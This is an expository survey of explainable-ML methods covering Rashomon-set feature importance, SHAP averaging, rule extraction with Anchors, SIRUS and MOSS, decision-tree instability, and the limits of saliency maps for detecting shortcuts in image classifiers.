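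Fisher and colleagues used the method to study COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. They could not inspect the tool, so they searched a flexible class of models for those that predicted its scores well. The range of reliance on race and sex across these models suggested that these features and their unmeasured proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the models relies on race and sex to the same degree as COMPAS does, which the published scores alone cannot confirm.

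### Importance distributions

An importance range can change a lot from sample to sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023), Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues drew 500 bootstrap samples from a simulated dataset of 124 cases. The Rashomon set had ten models in some samples and more than ten thousand in others. One feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample, which suggests that a model can fit the data well without it, but from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, which suggests that every good model relies on it.

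Donnelly and colleagues therefore combine the sets from many bootstrap samples. For each sample, they find the Rashomon set and calculate the share of its models in which the feature's importance is at most k. They then average these shares over the samples:

(1/B) Σ (number of good models with importance ≤ k) / (number of good models),

where B is the number of bootstrap samples. Repeating this for every k gives a full distribution of importance. Suppose one sample has 10 good models, of which 2 give the feature an importance of at most 0.1, and another has 10,000, of which 9,000 do. The average share is (20% + 90%)/2 = 55%. Pooling all the models would give about 90%, because the larger set would dominate.

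The share of good models that use a feature is not the probability that the feature matters in the real world. If 70% of good trees use a feature, that may be because many of them are almost identical. There are infinitely many linear models, so for them the method measures volume in the space of weights instead of counting, and the result can change if the same models are described with different parameters.

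Donnelly and colleagues prove that their estimates approach the importance in the true data-generating process, under the further assumption that models with errors similar to those of the true process also have similar importance scores. They argue that this is realistic for several model classes, including linear models. But the assumption fails when two columns are identical. If the true function uses only X₁, a model that uses only X₂ has the same errors but the opposite importance scores.

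The method also requires software that can find or sample the good models. Rudin and colleagues name programs that do this for sparse decision trees, sparse additive models and simple scoring systems. Fisher and colleagues described calculating exact importance ranges for neural networks as an open problem.

### Averaging over retrained models

*The Attribution Impossibility* recommends training M models with different random seeds and averaging each feature's SHAP score over them. Interchangeable features have the same expected score, so their averages move closer together as M grows. The averages will rarely be exactly equal, so the analyst still needs a rule for declaring a tie. The paper suggests a statistical test of whether the difference between the two averages could be due to chance.

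If the features do differ, averaging makes their order more reliable. Let Δ be the expected difference between their scores, and σ the standard deviation of that difference across retrained models. The average difference over M models has a standard error of σ/√M. If it is normally distributed, the average puts the features in the wrong order with probability Φ(−Δ√M/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Keeping this below 5% requires

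M ≥ 1.645² σ²/Δ² ≈ 2.71 σ²/Δ².

For perimeter and area in the breast-cancer data, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so the formula gives 2.71/0.0225 ≈ 120 models. A single model would get the order of the two features wrong about 44% of the time, and an average over 25 models would get it wrong about 23% of the time.

The paper reports that reversals disappeared at M = 50, although the formula predicts a 14% chance of the wrong order there. The experiment had only 50 models, so every average of 50 different models used all of them, and the order could not reverse.

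The formula is also hard to use when Δ is small relative to σ, which is when it is most needed. The paper advises estimating Δ and σ from five models, but the mean difference over five models has a standard error of 0.45σ, three times the true difference here. A pilot that happened to give Δ/σ = 0.6 would suggest that eight models are enough. If the true difference is zero, no number of models can establish an order.

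Averaging across models describes what a training procedure tends to produce from a particular dataset. Changing only the seed leaves out variation between samples, and training only one kind of model leaves out disagreements like those between the logistic regression and the additive model in the FICO data.

Averaging attributions across retrained models can also hide what a deployed model does. Suppose X₂ is a score based on an applicant's postcode, and a bank uses the model with weights (0.3, 0.7). If retrained models mostly have weights close to (1, 0), their average attribution for postcode will be near zero. An auditor who relied on that average would miss the deployed model's heavy use of postcode.

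The auditor can still rank features for this one model despite the impossibility theorem, because a single model has no conflicting orders to reconcile. *The Attribution Impossibility* describes an audit for proxies as a coin flip when a proxy and another feature are correlated and similarly important, but this applies to audits of two separately trained models. Two auditors who examine the same deployed model with the same method and background data should agree, except for differences caused by any random sampling in the explanation software.

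The same distinction matters for people who receive an explanation. The researchers simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features and trained 25 models. For 43% of rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on the model. Averaging the attributions across models gave each applicant one stable reason, and the paper recommends using it in customer notices. But if a single model made the decision, that reason may not be the one that led to the rejection. The bank should explain the decision with the deployed model's attributions, and can use the retrained models to warn applicants which reasons might change after the next update.

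## Rules and decision trees

A rule such as "if income is below 20,000 and debt is above 5,000, predict default" is easier to read than a list of importance scores, but its meaning depends on where it came from. As described earlier, an algorithm can learn rules directly from the labels or extract them from a complex model. Other methods, such as Anchors, produce local rules, each made for a single prediction but meant to hold for similar cases too.

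A rule's *coverage* is the share of cases that meet its conditions, and its *precision* is the share of those cases for which its conclusion is right. If 20 of 1,000 loan applicants meet the conditions and 18 of the 20 default, the rule's coverage is 2% and its precision is 0.90. For a rule learned from data, both numbers are calculated from real cases, and a conclusion is right if it matches the recorded label. For a rule extracted from a model, "right" usually means that the conclusion matches the model's prediction. Anchors also compares the rule with the model, but on perturbed cases. If a rule matches a model's yes/no predictions in 95% of the cases it covers, and the model is right in 80% of those cases, the rule's precision against the labels could be from 0.75 to 0.85.

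Extracted rules can match a model's predictions without using the same features. In the two-feature example with ρ = 0.99, X₁ and X₂ lie on opposite sides of zero in only 4.5% of cases. If a model predicts 1 whenever X₂ is above zero, a rule that uses only X₁ can reproduce more than 95% of its predictions. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared 12 ways to approximate a forest, using 11 simulations and 67 benchmark datasets. For classification, the rule-extraction method inTrees had the best overall results on the benchmarks. But in the simulations, picking a single representative tree from the forest came closest to using the same features as the forest.

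### Rules with few cases

A rule that is right in 18 of 20 cases may be much less precise than 0.90. The 95% *Wilson interval* contains every true precision p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p̂ is the observed precision and n the number of cases covered. For 18 of 20 cases, the interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.97. For 180 of 200, it runs from 0.85 to 0.93.

The interval assumes that the analyst chose the rule before seeing these cases. Suppose instead that a program tries 100 rules, each covering a different 20 cases and each with a true precision of 0.70. Each rule has only a 3.5% chance of being right in 18 or more of its cases, but there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 100 will be. The program would then report a precision of 0.90 or higher for a rule that will be right in 70% of new cases. Real candidate rules overlap, so 100 of them give fewer independent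 chances, but there can be far more than 100 candidates. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) starts from a model with 500 trees and 32,000 rules.

Measuring a rule's precision on cases not used in the search removes this optimistic bias. However, if the rule covers 2% of cases, 1,000 new cases will include only about 20 that it covers.

Each condition added to a rule reduces the number of cases the rule covers. If every condition holds for 30% of cases, independently of the others, a rule with two conditions covers 90 of 1,000 cases and a rule with four covers about 8. Correlation makes some combinations rarer. In the two-feature example, X₁ is above zero and X₂ below zero in 25% of cases if the features are independent, but in only 7% at ρ = 0.9. A sample of 200 would contain about 14 such cases instead of 50.

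### Anchors on cases that do not occur

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, call a rule A an anchor for a case x if x meets its conditions and

P(f(z) = f(x) | A) ≥ τ.

Here z is a random perturbed case that meets the conditions, and τ is a threshold, set to 0.95. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it samples perturbed cases to estimate which addition gives the highest precision, and it stops once precision has reached τ with high statistical confidence. Coverage is also measured on perturbed cases, not real ones, as the share to which the rule applies.

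For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the rule's conditions fixed and take the rest of the row from another case. This preserves the correlations among the remaining features but breaks their correlations with the features in the rule. For text, according to *A Sea of Words* (2022), the software keeps or replaces each word outside the rule independently of the others, which breaks the correlations among those words too.

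An anchor can therefore have high precision mainly because of cases that hardly ever occur. Suppose a laboratory runs two tests for the same infection on every patient. Each test is positive for 4% of patients, and 95% of patients with a positive first test also have a positive second test. A model flags patients for retesting if their two results disagree. One flagged patient has a positive first test and a negative second one, and Anchors tests the rule "if the first test is positive, flag the patient". When it takes the second result from other patients, that result is negative 96% of the time, so the rule's precision is above the threshold of 0.95. But the model flags only 5% of real patients with a positive first test.

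Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, tested anchors on a model that tells handwritten 3s from 5s. They generated anchors for 50 images with a precision threshold of 0.95. To measure precision on more realistic cases, they trained a second model on the distribution of the images and drew 10,000 samples that matched the pixels in each anchor. On average, the classifier gave the same prediction for only 66% of these samples. The average was 98% on census data with 11 features, so precision varies greatly between datasets. Both figures depend on how well the second model captures the real distribution.

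Anchors for different cases can also contradict each other. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) generated anchors for four kinds of model on each of three datasets. Every combination of model and dataset produced pairs of anchors that covered some of the same inputs but gave opposite predictions. Both anchors in a pair could still have their stated precision, because the overlap may consist of the few exceptions that each rule allows. But a person whose case falls in the overlap could receive either rule as the explanation.

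More realistic perturbations are one remedy. *GANchors* (2019) generates images with a neural network, whereas the original method pastes parts of one photograph over another. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) defines precision using the conditional distribution of the data, which analysts have to estimate, as they do for conditional Shapley values. A simpler check is to find the real cases that meet a rule's conditions and count how often the model gives the same prediction. If there are only 20 such cases, the result will be as uncertain as in the earlier example.

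### How a tree changes with its data

When two features are nearly tied for a tree's first split, a few cases can determine which one the tree uses. Suppose 50 of 100 patients respond to a drug. Gene A is highly active in 50 patients, 40 of whom respond, so a split on A reduces the Gini index by 0.180. Gene B is highly active in 49 patients, 39 of whom respond, so a split on B reduces it by 0.168, and the tree splits on A.

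Removing two patients makes the tree split on B instead. One responded and had high A but low B, and the other did not respond and had low A but high B. Without them, the reductions are 0.175 for A and 0.188 for B. Every rule in the tree includes the first split, so every rule changes. The later splits may change too, because each branch now contains different patients. Yet the splits on A and B are about equally accurate, since A classifies 78 of the remaining 98 patients correctly and B classifies 79.

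*SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) recounts Breiman's 2001 observation that removing 2–3% of the training cases at random can produce a quite different tree. The tree doesn't show that another split was nearly as good. *Boosted decision trees* calls this masking, where a feature that is always slightly worse than another may never appear in the tree, although it would become important if the other were missing. Some programs therefore report a *surrogate split*, the split on another feature that divides the cases most similarly to the chosen split.

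Correlated features make near ties common. In the two-feature example with a yes/no label and ρ = 0.99, the rules "predict 1 if X₁ is above zero" and "predict 1 if X₂ is above zero" disagree in about nine of 200 cases. Only these nine cases can show which rule is better. With clean labels, the X₁ rule matches all nine. The X₂ rule matches more of the nine labels than the X₁ rule about 5% of the time if a quarter of the labels are wrong, and about 27% of the time if 40% are wrong.

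### Label noise and tree depth

Label noise also affects how deep a tree should be. Suppose a tree could split a group of cases into two halves of m cases each and predict the share of positive labels in each half. Compared with making one prediction for the whole group, the split lowers the expected squared error by

(d/2)² − v/(2m),

where d is the true difference between the two shares and v is the average variance of the labels within the halves. The first term is the benefit of no longer giving different cases the same prediction. The second is the cost of estimating each share from m cases instead of 2m.

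If the true shares are 0.8 and 0.5 and each half has 20 cases, the split removes 0.0225 of error and adds 0.0051, for a net reduction of 0.0174. Flipping a quarter of the labels changes the shares to 0.65 and 0.5. The split then removes 0.0056 and adds 0.0060, so the tree predicts slightly better without it. With 100 cases in each half, the split adds only 0.0012 and is worth making again. The effect of label noise in this example agrees with experiments by Semenova and colleagues, in which cross-validation chose shallower trees as label noise increased.

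A decision tree may leave out a split for a real difference because the data are too noisy or too few to estimate it. A deeper tree would include the split, but would also include more rules that only isolate wrong labels.

A common way to choose the depth is to grow a large tree, prune it, and keep the version with the lowest error on separate cases. Stopping growth early is quicker but can miss rules that need two conditions. In the earlier coin-flip example, neither flip alone reduces impurity, so a tree that must reduce impurity at every split will never make the first one.

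### SIRUS

SIRUS, which stands for "Stable and Interpretable Rule Set", looks for rules that recur across many trees. Bénard and colleagues introduced it for classification and extended it to numerical outcomes in *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020). The algorithm has four steps:

1. It computes the deciles of each feature and grows a random forest whose trees may split only at those values. Otherwise, one tree might split at 64.8 degrees and another at 65.1, and the two would count as different rules.
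2. It turns the path to every node into a rule and keeps the rules that occur in more than a chosen share of the trees.
3. It removes any rule whose predictions are a weighted sum of those from more frequent rules.
4. It combines the remaining rules, by simple averaging for classification and with non-negative weights for numerical outcomes.

SIRUS produced seven rules from data on 887 Titanic passengers. The first gives a survival rate of 19% for men and 74% for women. Another gives 95% for women in first or second class and 25% for everyone else.

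Bénard and colleagues measure stability by comparing two lists of rules, A and B, with the Dice–Sørensen index,

2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

where |A| is the number of rules in A. Two lists of ten rules that share six score 0.6. They split each dataset into ten parts, built a list from each set of nine parts, and averaged the index over all pairs of lists. They compared SIRUS with two older methods that also take rules from many trees. RuleFit selects rules from boosted trees with a Lasso, and Node harvest selects and weights rules from a random forest. The table shows the results for five of their eight datasets. Higher stability and lower unexplained variance are better.

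| Dataset | Stability: RuleFit | Node harvest | SIRUS | Unexplained variance: RuleFit | Node harvest | SIRUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Housing | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Diabetes | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Machine | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Abalone | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

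SIRUS was much more stable on all five datasets, and its lists were shorter, with 6 to 12 rules compared with 21 to 58 for the other two methods. Bénard and colleagues attribute RuleFit's instability mainly to the Lasso, whose selection among strongly correlated rules is erratic. They describe SIRUS as slightly less accurate than RuleFit. That understates the gap on the Housing data, where SIRUS left almost twice as much variance unexplained. With about 50 rules, its unexplained variance there fell from 0.30 to 0.20.

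The stability scores are probably higher than they would be for separate studies, because any two training sets share 89% of their cases. However, Bénard and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the index for two independent samples approaches 1 as the samples grow.

### Combining stability with accuracy

SIRUS selects rules by how often they occur, without checking how well they predict together. *MOSS* (Liu and Mazumder, 2025) instead searches for the set of rules that fits the data best, among sets whose frequencies in the forest add up to at least a chosen minimum. Lowering this minimum slightly can allow rules that fit much better.

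Liu and Mazumder used three methods, SIRUS, MOSS and RuleFit, to build lists of nine rules from five training samples of the Galaxy dataset. Two SIRUS rules appeared in all five of that method's lists, compared with four MOSS rules and no RuleFit rules. On new cases, SIRUS explained 74% of the variance, MOSS 83% and RuleFit 85%. In a larger comparison on about 30 datasets, SIRUS was the most stable method but nearly the least accurate. On 24 of those datasets, a version of MOSS was about as stable as SIRUS and explained on average 10% more of the variance, in relative terms.

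*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents a program that lists the Rashomon set of small decision trees, so an analyst can count how many of the good trees contain a particular rule instead of relying on the output of a single algorithm.

### Stable rules about the wrong feature

If a rule recurs across independent samples, the procedure would probably find it again in another sample from the same population, but the rule may still concern a feature that has no effect on the outcome. Suppose the two-feature example with ρ = 0.9 also had four features unrelated to everything else. By default, SIRUS would choose each split from two of the six features at random. In a large sample, a tree starts with X₁ whenever X₁ is one of the two, which happens in 33% of trees. It starts with X₂ when the two include X₂ but not X₁, which happens in 27%. In the ozone data, SIRUS kept rules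 that occurred in only 4% of trees, so a rule about X₂ would easily qualify.

More data would make this result more stable, because the 27% comes from the correlation and the way the forest chooses its splits. The rule "if X₂ is above zero, predict 1" would also pass a test on new cases, since with a yes/no label its precision is 0.86 in the whole population. A hospital could use the rule for prediction as long as the correlation persists, but a drug that lowered X₂ alone would not change the outcome.

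A stable list can also leave out true rules. Rules with many conditions are more sensitive to changes in the data, so they recur less often, and SIRUS mostly keeps rules with one or two conditions. If a drug is dangerous only for patients who are old, have kidney disease and take a certain second medicine, the rule that describes them might never appear on the list.

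## Shortcuts in image data and saliency maps

A shortcut, or spurious signal, predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. In images, a shortcut is often visible, such as a watermark or a hospital tag. Developers therefore use saliency maps to look for shortcuts, assuming that a map will highlight a shortcut if the model relies on it.

### How a mark comes to predict the label

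Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, describe a cancer dataset that combines X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre. The cancer centre prints a timestamp in the corner of its images. If each place contributes 1,000 images, and 600 of the centre's and 100 of the hospital's show cancer, a model that predicts cancer whenever it finds a timestamp is right for 1,500 of the 2,000 images. A model that never predicts cancer is right for 1,300. The timestamp predicts the label only because sicker patients go to the cancer centre, and within either place it carries no information about who has cancer.

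More images from the same two places would not weaken this correlation, and testing on such images would not expose the problem. But if the general hospital also started printing timestamps, the rule would predict cancer for all its patients and be wrong about 90% of them.

A scanner can leave a trace in an image that has the same effect, even if the trace is invisible. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. This could happen if, for example, staff scan emergency patients on a different machine.

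### Horse photographs and COVID-19 radiographs

The best-known shortcut comes from PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs for testing image classifiers. Its compilers gathered the images automatically from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined how a classifier recognised these horses. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output score backwards through its layers to give each pixel a share.

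Their program SpRAy then grouped the heatmaps by similarity and found four strategies. The classifier looked for a horse and rider, for hurdles and other riding equipment, for a source tag in upright images, or for a source tag in wide ones. Test accuracy could not have revealed that the classifier relied on the tag, because the test photographs came from the same source. The researchers noticed the tag through the maps and confirmed from the dataset that it was common on horse pictures.

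*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* adds that the map of a single test image can reveal such behaviour in an extreme case. That is true only if the map would look different for a model that ignores the tag.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported that their systems accurately detected the disease in chest radiographs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such systems relied on confounding factors and failed at new hospitals. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* lists side markers, annotations and image borders among the shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues blame how researchers obtained the training data, which they call "a nearly ideal scenario" for learning shortcuts. If the positive images come from one collection and the negative ones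 from another, any difference between the collections predicts the label.

According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, DeGrave and colleagues used generative adversarial networks, which can produce altered versions of an image, as well as saliency maps. The predictions failed in tests at new hospitals, and the maps and altered images suggested why. DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing on outside data is not enough to rule out shortcuts, since a shortcut may also work at another hospital.

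A map also does not explain why a mark predicts the label. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, a heatmap for a COVID-19 patient highlighted the letter R, which marks the patient's right side. The paper suggests that newer machines may print the letter more often, that hospitals in badly affected regions may use such machines, or that staff may find the letter easier to place when a patient lies face down. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, maps highlighted the lower lungs but also tubes, monitor wires and annotations, which the paper describes as "possibly" shortcuts. This caution is justified because highlighting a tube does not prove that the prediction would change without it.

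### Models trained to use a shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps on models whose shortcuts they had chosen. The models estimated bone age from hand radiographs, graded arthritis from knee radiographs or recognised dog breeds. Before training, the researchers added one signal to the images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

To check that a model relied on the signal, they took images without it that the model had assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how many moved to the marked class. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% moved, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class. They then compared heatmaps with a similarity index on which 1 means identical, 0.5 to 0.7 moderately similar and 0.2 to 0.4 weakly similar. There were three measures:

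- *Known signal*: the spurious model's map of a marked image, compared with an ideal map that highlights only the signal.
- *Unknown signal*: the two models' maps of the same unmarked image. If they are alike, a user who has only unmarked images gets no warning.
- *False alarm*: the two models' maps of the same marked image. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map. High similarity means that a user may suspect a model that ignores the signal.

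The table gives the results for plain gradient maps and the hospital tag, using the variant for false alarms.

| Task | Known signal | False alarm | Unknown signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Dog breed | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.42 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as much when the model ignored it as when the model relied on it. For dog breeds, the normal model's maps were even closer to the ideal map. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that passes back only positive signals, did best with known tags, at 0.76 to 0.88, but it also generally gave the most false alarms. All the methods had trouble with the blurred background, even when it was a known signal.

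Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut. The last column supports this less clearly than they suggest. A similarity of 0.37 is weak on their scale, so the two models' maps did differ. But two normal models trained with different random seeds might differ just as much, and the measure does not include that comparison.

Zhou and colleagues found that maps can also miss much of a shortcut. They trained 100 classifiers on pairs of similar bird species with randomly assigned labels. They altered every image that had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or changing the brightness of a region. Only the alteration could predict the label, so the 70% of models that exceeded 95% accuracy must have relied on it. A correct map would put nearly all its importance in the region where the alteration could appear, even for unaltered images, because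 the absence of an alteration is also evidence. SHAP came closest, but when the region covered 40% of the image, it put only 69% of the importance there on average, compared with 40% for a random map.

To test whether people could use the explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to assess the dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals. The table shows median ratings for SmoothGrad (which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image), a concept-based method, a list of influential training images, and predictions without an explanation.

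| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept-based | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the participants who had both a warning and the concept-based method rejected the spurious model. That method tests a concept the user names, so these participants knew from the warning what to test. Even without a warning, saliency maps lowered the spurious model's median rating from 4 to 3, while participants without explanations gave both models a 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer could easily still deploy a model rated neither good nor bad.

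### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favourable result with a different test. They replaced the human user with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the model behind it relies on a shortcut. For each of three signals (a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations of new images from the other 30 of each kind, where guessing would be right half the time.

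With Integrated Gradients heatmaps, the classifier was 72% to 83% accurate on one dataset of simple shapes and 99% to 100% accurate on another. On the second dataset, it was almost as accurate for unmarked images from classes unrelated to the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in these heatmaps that a person could use.

The two results are compatible. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people or a fixed similarity index could recognise a shortcut, while Cardozo and colleagues tested whether the maps contained any information about it. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier also had 70 examples of models that used the shortcut and were labelled as using it. An auditor with one model and an unknown shortcut has no such examples, and could not produce them without first guessing the shortcut.

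Cardozo and colleagues built artificial "ideal" heatmaps, which highlight the stripe if the model would use it and the shape otherwise. For unmarked images from other classes, the ideal heatmaps are the same for both kinds of model, and the classifier did no better than chance. The real heatmaps for these images, which it classified with high accuracy, must therefore have contained some other difference between the two groups of models. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that learning a shortcut also changes how a model processes unrelated classes.

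The criticism of the earlier similarity scores is convincing. In a simple test case, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known signals, only slightly below the 1.000 that ideal heatmaps scored. The classifier's accuracy on the same noise was 51%.

### Visual salience

Saliency maps may highlight a tag that a model ignores because the tag stands out visually. *Feature salience*, published in February 2026, tested this with three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, and the third version had no watermarks. For each version, the researchers trained convolutional networks on five random splits of the data, with five random starts per split.

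The table shows the networks' AUROC, which is the probability that a random dog image gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat image. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Training images | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row shows that the confounded networks relied on the watermark. They ranked images less accurately on the balanced test set than on images without watermarks. This makes sense because removing every watermark lowers all the "dog" scores together, whereas in a balanced test set the watermark raises the scores of marked cats above those of unmarked dogs.

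The researchers then made two copies of each test image, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based form of SHAP, Deconvolution and two forms of LRP. For each map, they divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average importance of all pixels. The watermark covers about 12% of the image, so a ratio of 2 means its pixels received about 24% of the total importance.

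The ratio was about 2 for watermarked images and about 1 for unmarked ones, whichever version of the data the network was trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variance in the ratio, depending on the method, while the choice between confounded and balanced training data explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network, behaved much like the attribution methods. A bright watermark in one of these maps is therefore almost no evidence of whether the network used it as a shortcut.

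The type of training did make some difference, explaining 8% to 31% of the variance when all three types were compared. The watermark had the most importance in networks trained without watermarks, which is the opposite of what someone looking for shortcuts would expect. This is probably because the mark was new to those networks.

A second experiment reversed the colour code, so that dark pixels had high values and light ones low values. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them equally well. But the light watermark now received less importance in the SHAP maps, in one form of LRP and in most of the Integrated Gradients maps. Part of the reason is that Integrated Gradients gives a score near zero to any pixel whose value is close to the baseline, which was zero here. Some of the effect that the paper attributes to salience may come from this baseline,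 and a different baseline might reduce that effect.

A third experiment altered the brightness of whole images of animals and vehicles. Most methods again gave more importance to lightness in brighter images, regardless of what the networks had learned. The exception was deconvolution, which gave extra importance to lightness in both darkened and brightened images only when the network had learned brightness as a shortcut.

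The researchers took the absolute value of every score before averaging, which limits what the watermark result can show. Suppose a watermark's four pixels each score +2 for "dog" in one network, but score +2, −2, +2 and −2 in another. The average absolute score is 2 in both networks, but the scores sum to 8 in the first and 0 in the second, so the watermark pushes the prediction towards "dog" only in the first. A confounded network might show such a consistent push more often than a balanced one, but the published ratio would not reveal this difference.

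The result is therefore strong evidence against judging a shortcut by how brightly a map highlights it, which is how people usually read heatmaps. It does not prove that the maps contain no information about training, and Cardozo and colleagues' classifier suggests that they can contain some. The watermark's role in training might also explain more than 3% of the variance if the shortcut were stronger, with a watermark on every dog and no cat. The researchers used one standard type of network and the methods' default settings. A balanced network may also benefit from using the watermark's pixels, since they cover part of the animal and can help it subtract the watermark, which then acts as a suppressor.

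### Errors at new hospitals

Some hospitals might also use saliency maps to warn doctors that a particular prediction is wrong. But a prediction that relies on a shortcut can still be right, and predictions can be wrong for other reasons. In the timestamp example, all 2,000 predictions rely on the shortcut and 500 of them are wrong. A perfect shortcut detector would flag all 2,000, so it could not distinguish the errors from the correct predictions.

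Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this use. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on other NIH radiographs and on images from Stanford and Hanoi. Each pairing of a radiograph with a possible finding, such as pneumonia, counted as one decision, for a total of 303,768 decisions per model. When the models reported a finding, they were wrong 47% to 66% of the time, depending on the model and site.

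The researchers summarised each map by its *enrichment*, the share of importance inside the chest region divided by the share of the image that region covers. Enrichment is 1 if importance is spread evenly, and lower if it falls mostly near the edges of the image. They then trained an error detector on NIH data using two measures of the model's confidence, how far the score was from the decision threshold and whether the prediction stayed the same on a mirrored copy of the image. To these they added enrichment from Grad-CAM, a method that makes coarse heatmaps from a network's internal feature maps.

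For both models at all three sites, the results rule out that adding enrichment improves the AUROC for separating correct decisions from errors by more than 0.011. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, adding it lowered the AUROC by 0.023. In the NIH data, reported findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after adjusting for confidence, so the detector gave enrichment a negative weight. In Hanoi, findings with more concentrated maps were more often right, so this weight had the wrong sign.

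Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal came from differences in which findings the model reported at each hospital. The NIH labels come from automatic analysis of written reports, so some apparent errors may be real findings that the labels missed.

For their convolutional network, the mathematics also explains why the total amount of highlighting cannot help. Before Grad-CAM removes negative values, the map M for a finding satisfies

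Σ M(u, v) = HW(z − b),

where the sum runs over all positions, H and W are the map's height and width, z is the model's score for the finding and b is a constant. The total therefore only restates the score. The location of the highlights could still add information, but false findings usually rest on evidence in the chest, just as true ones do.

Refitting the detector with local labels did not improve its detection of wrongly reported findings, but in some cases it improved its detection of missed findings, by up to 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford. Chapagai and colleagues recommend using local labels to adjust the decision thresholds instead. With the NIH threshold, the convolutional network's detection rate for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to under 1% at Stanford, although the network still ranked these patients fairly well.

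These results concern only one summary of the maps, enrichment. Enrichment could fall if a model relied on a tag in the corner, but it would not fall if the model relied on a chest drain, because the drain lies inside the chest region. The experiment therefore does not show whether maps can help find shortcuts at a new hospital.

### Comparing models and editing images

More useful methods combine many maps, compare several models on the same images, or edit the images instead of using maps. Comparing models helps with the salience problem because a bright watermark is equally bright for every model.

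SpRAy needs no list of suspected shortcuts, but it groups maps largely by where the highlights are, so a watermark that appears in different places may end up in several groups. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) instead averages importance over named parts of each image, such as eyes, mane or watermark, and then combines the results from many images. The method takes the absolute value only after averaging within each part, so positive and negative scores in the same part can cancel.

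Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra images. On a test set where every image had a watermark, the watermark ranked clearly among the most important parts once at least 15% of the zebras in training had carried one. Accuracy hardly changed until the share passed 25%. The method could therefore have caught a shortcut like the one in the PASCAL VOC horses, about 20% of which had a watermark. But it needs a program that can find and name the parts, and Hinns and Martens had added "watermark" to the list themselves. They also trained no networks on equal numbers of watermarked horses and zebras, so their experiment can't show whether the watermark ranked highly because it predicted zebras or just because it had appeared in training.

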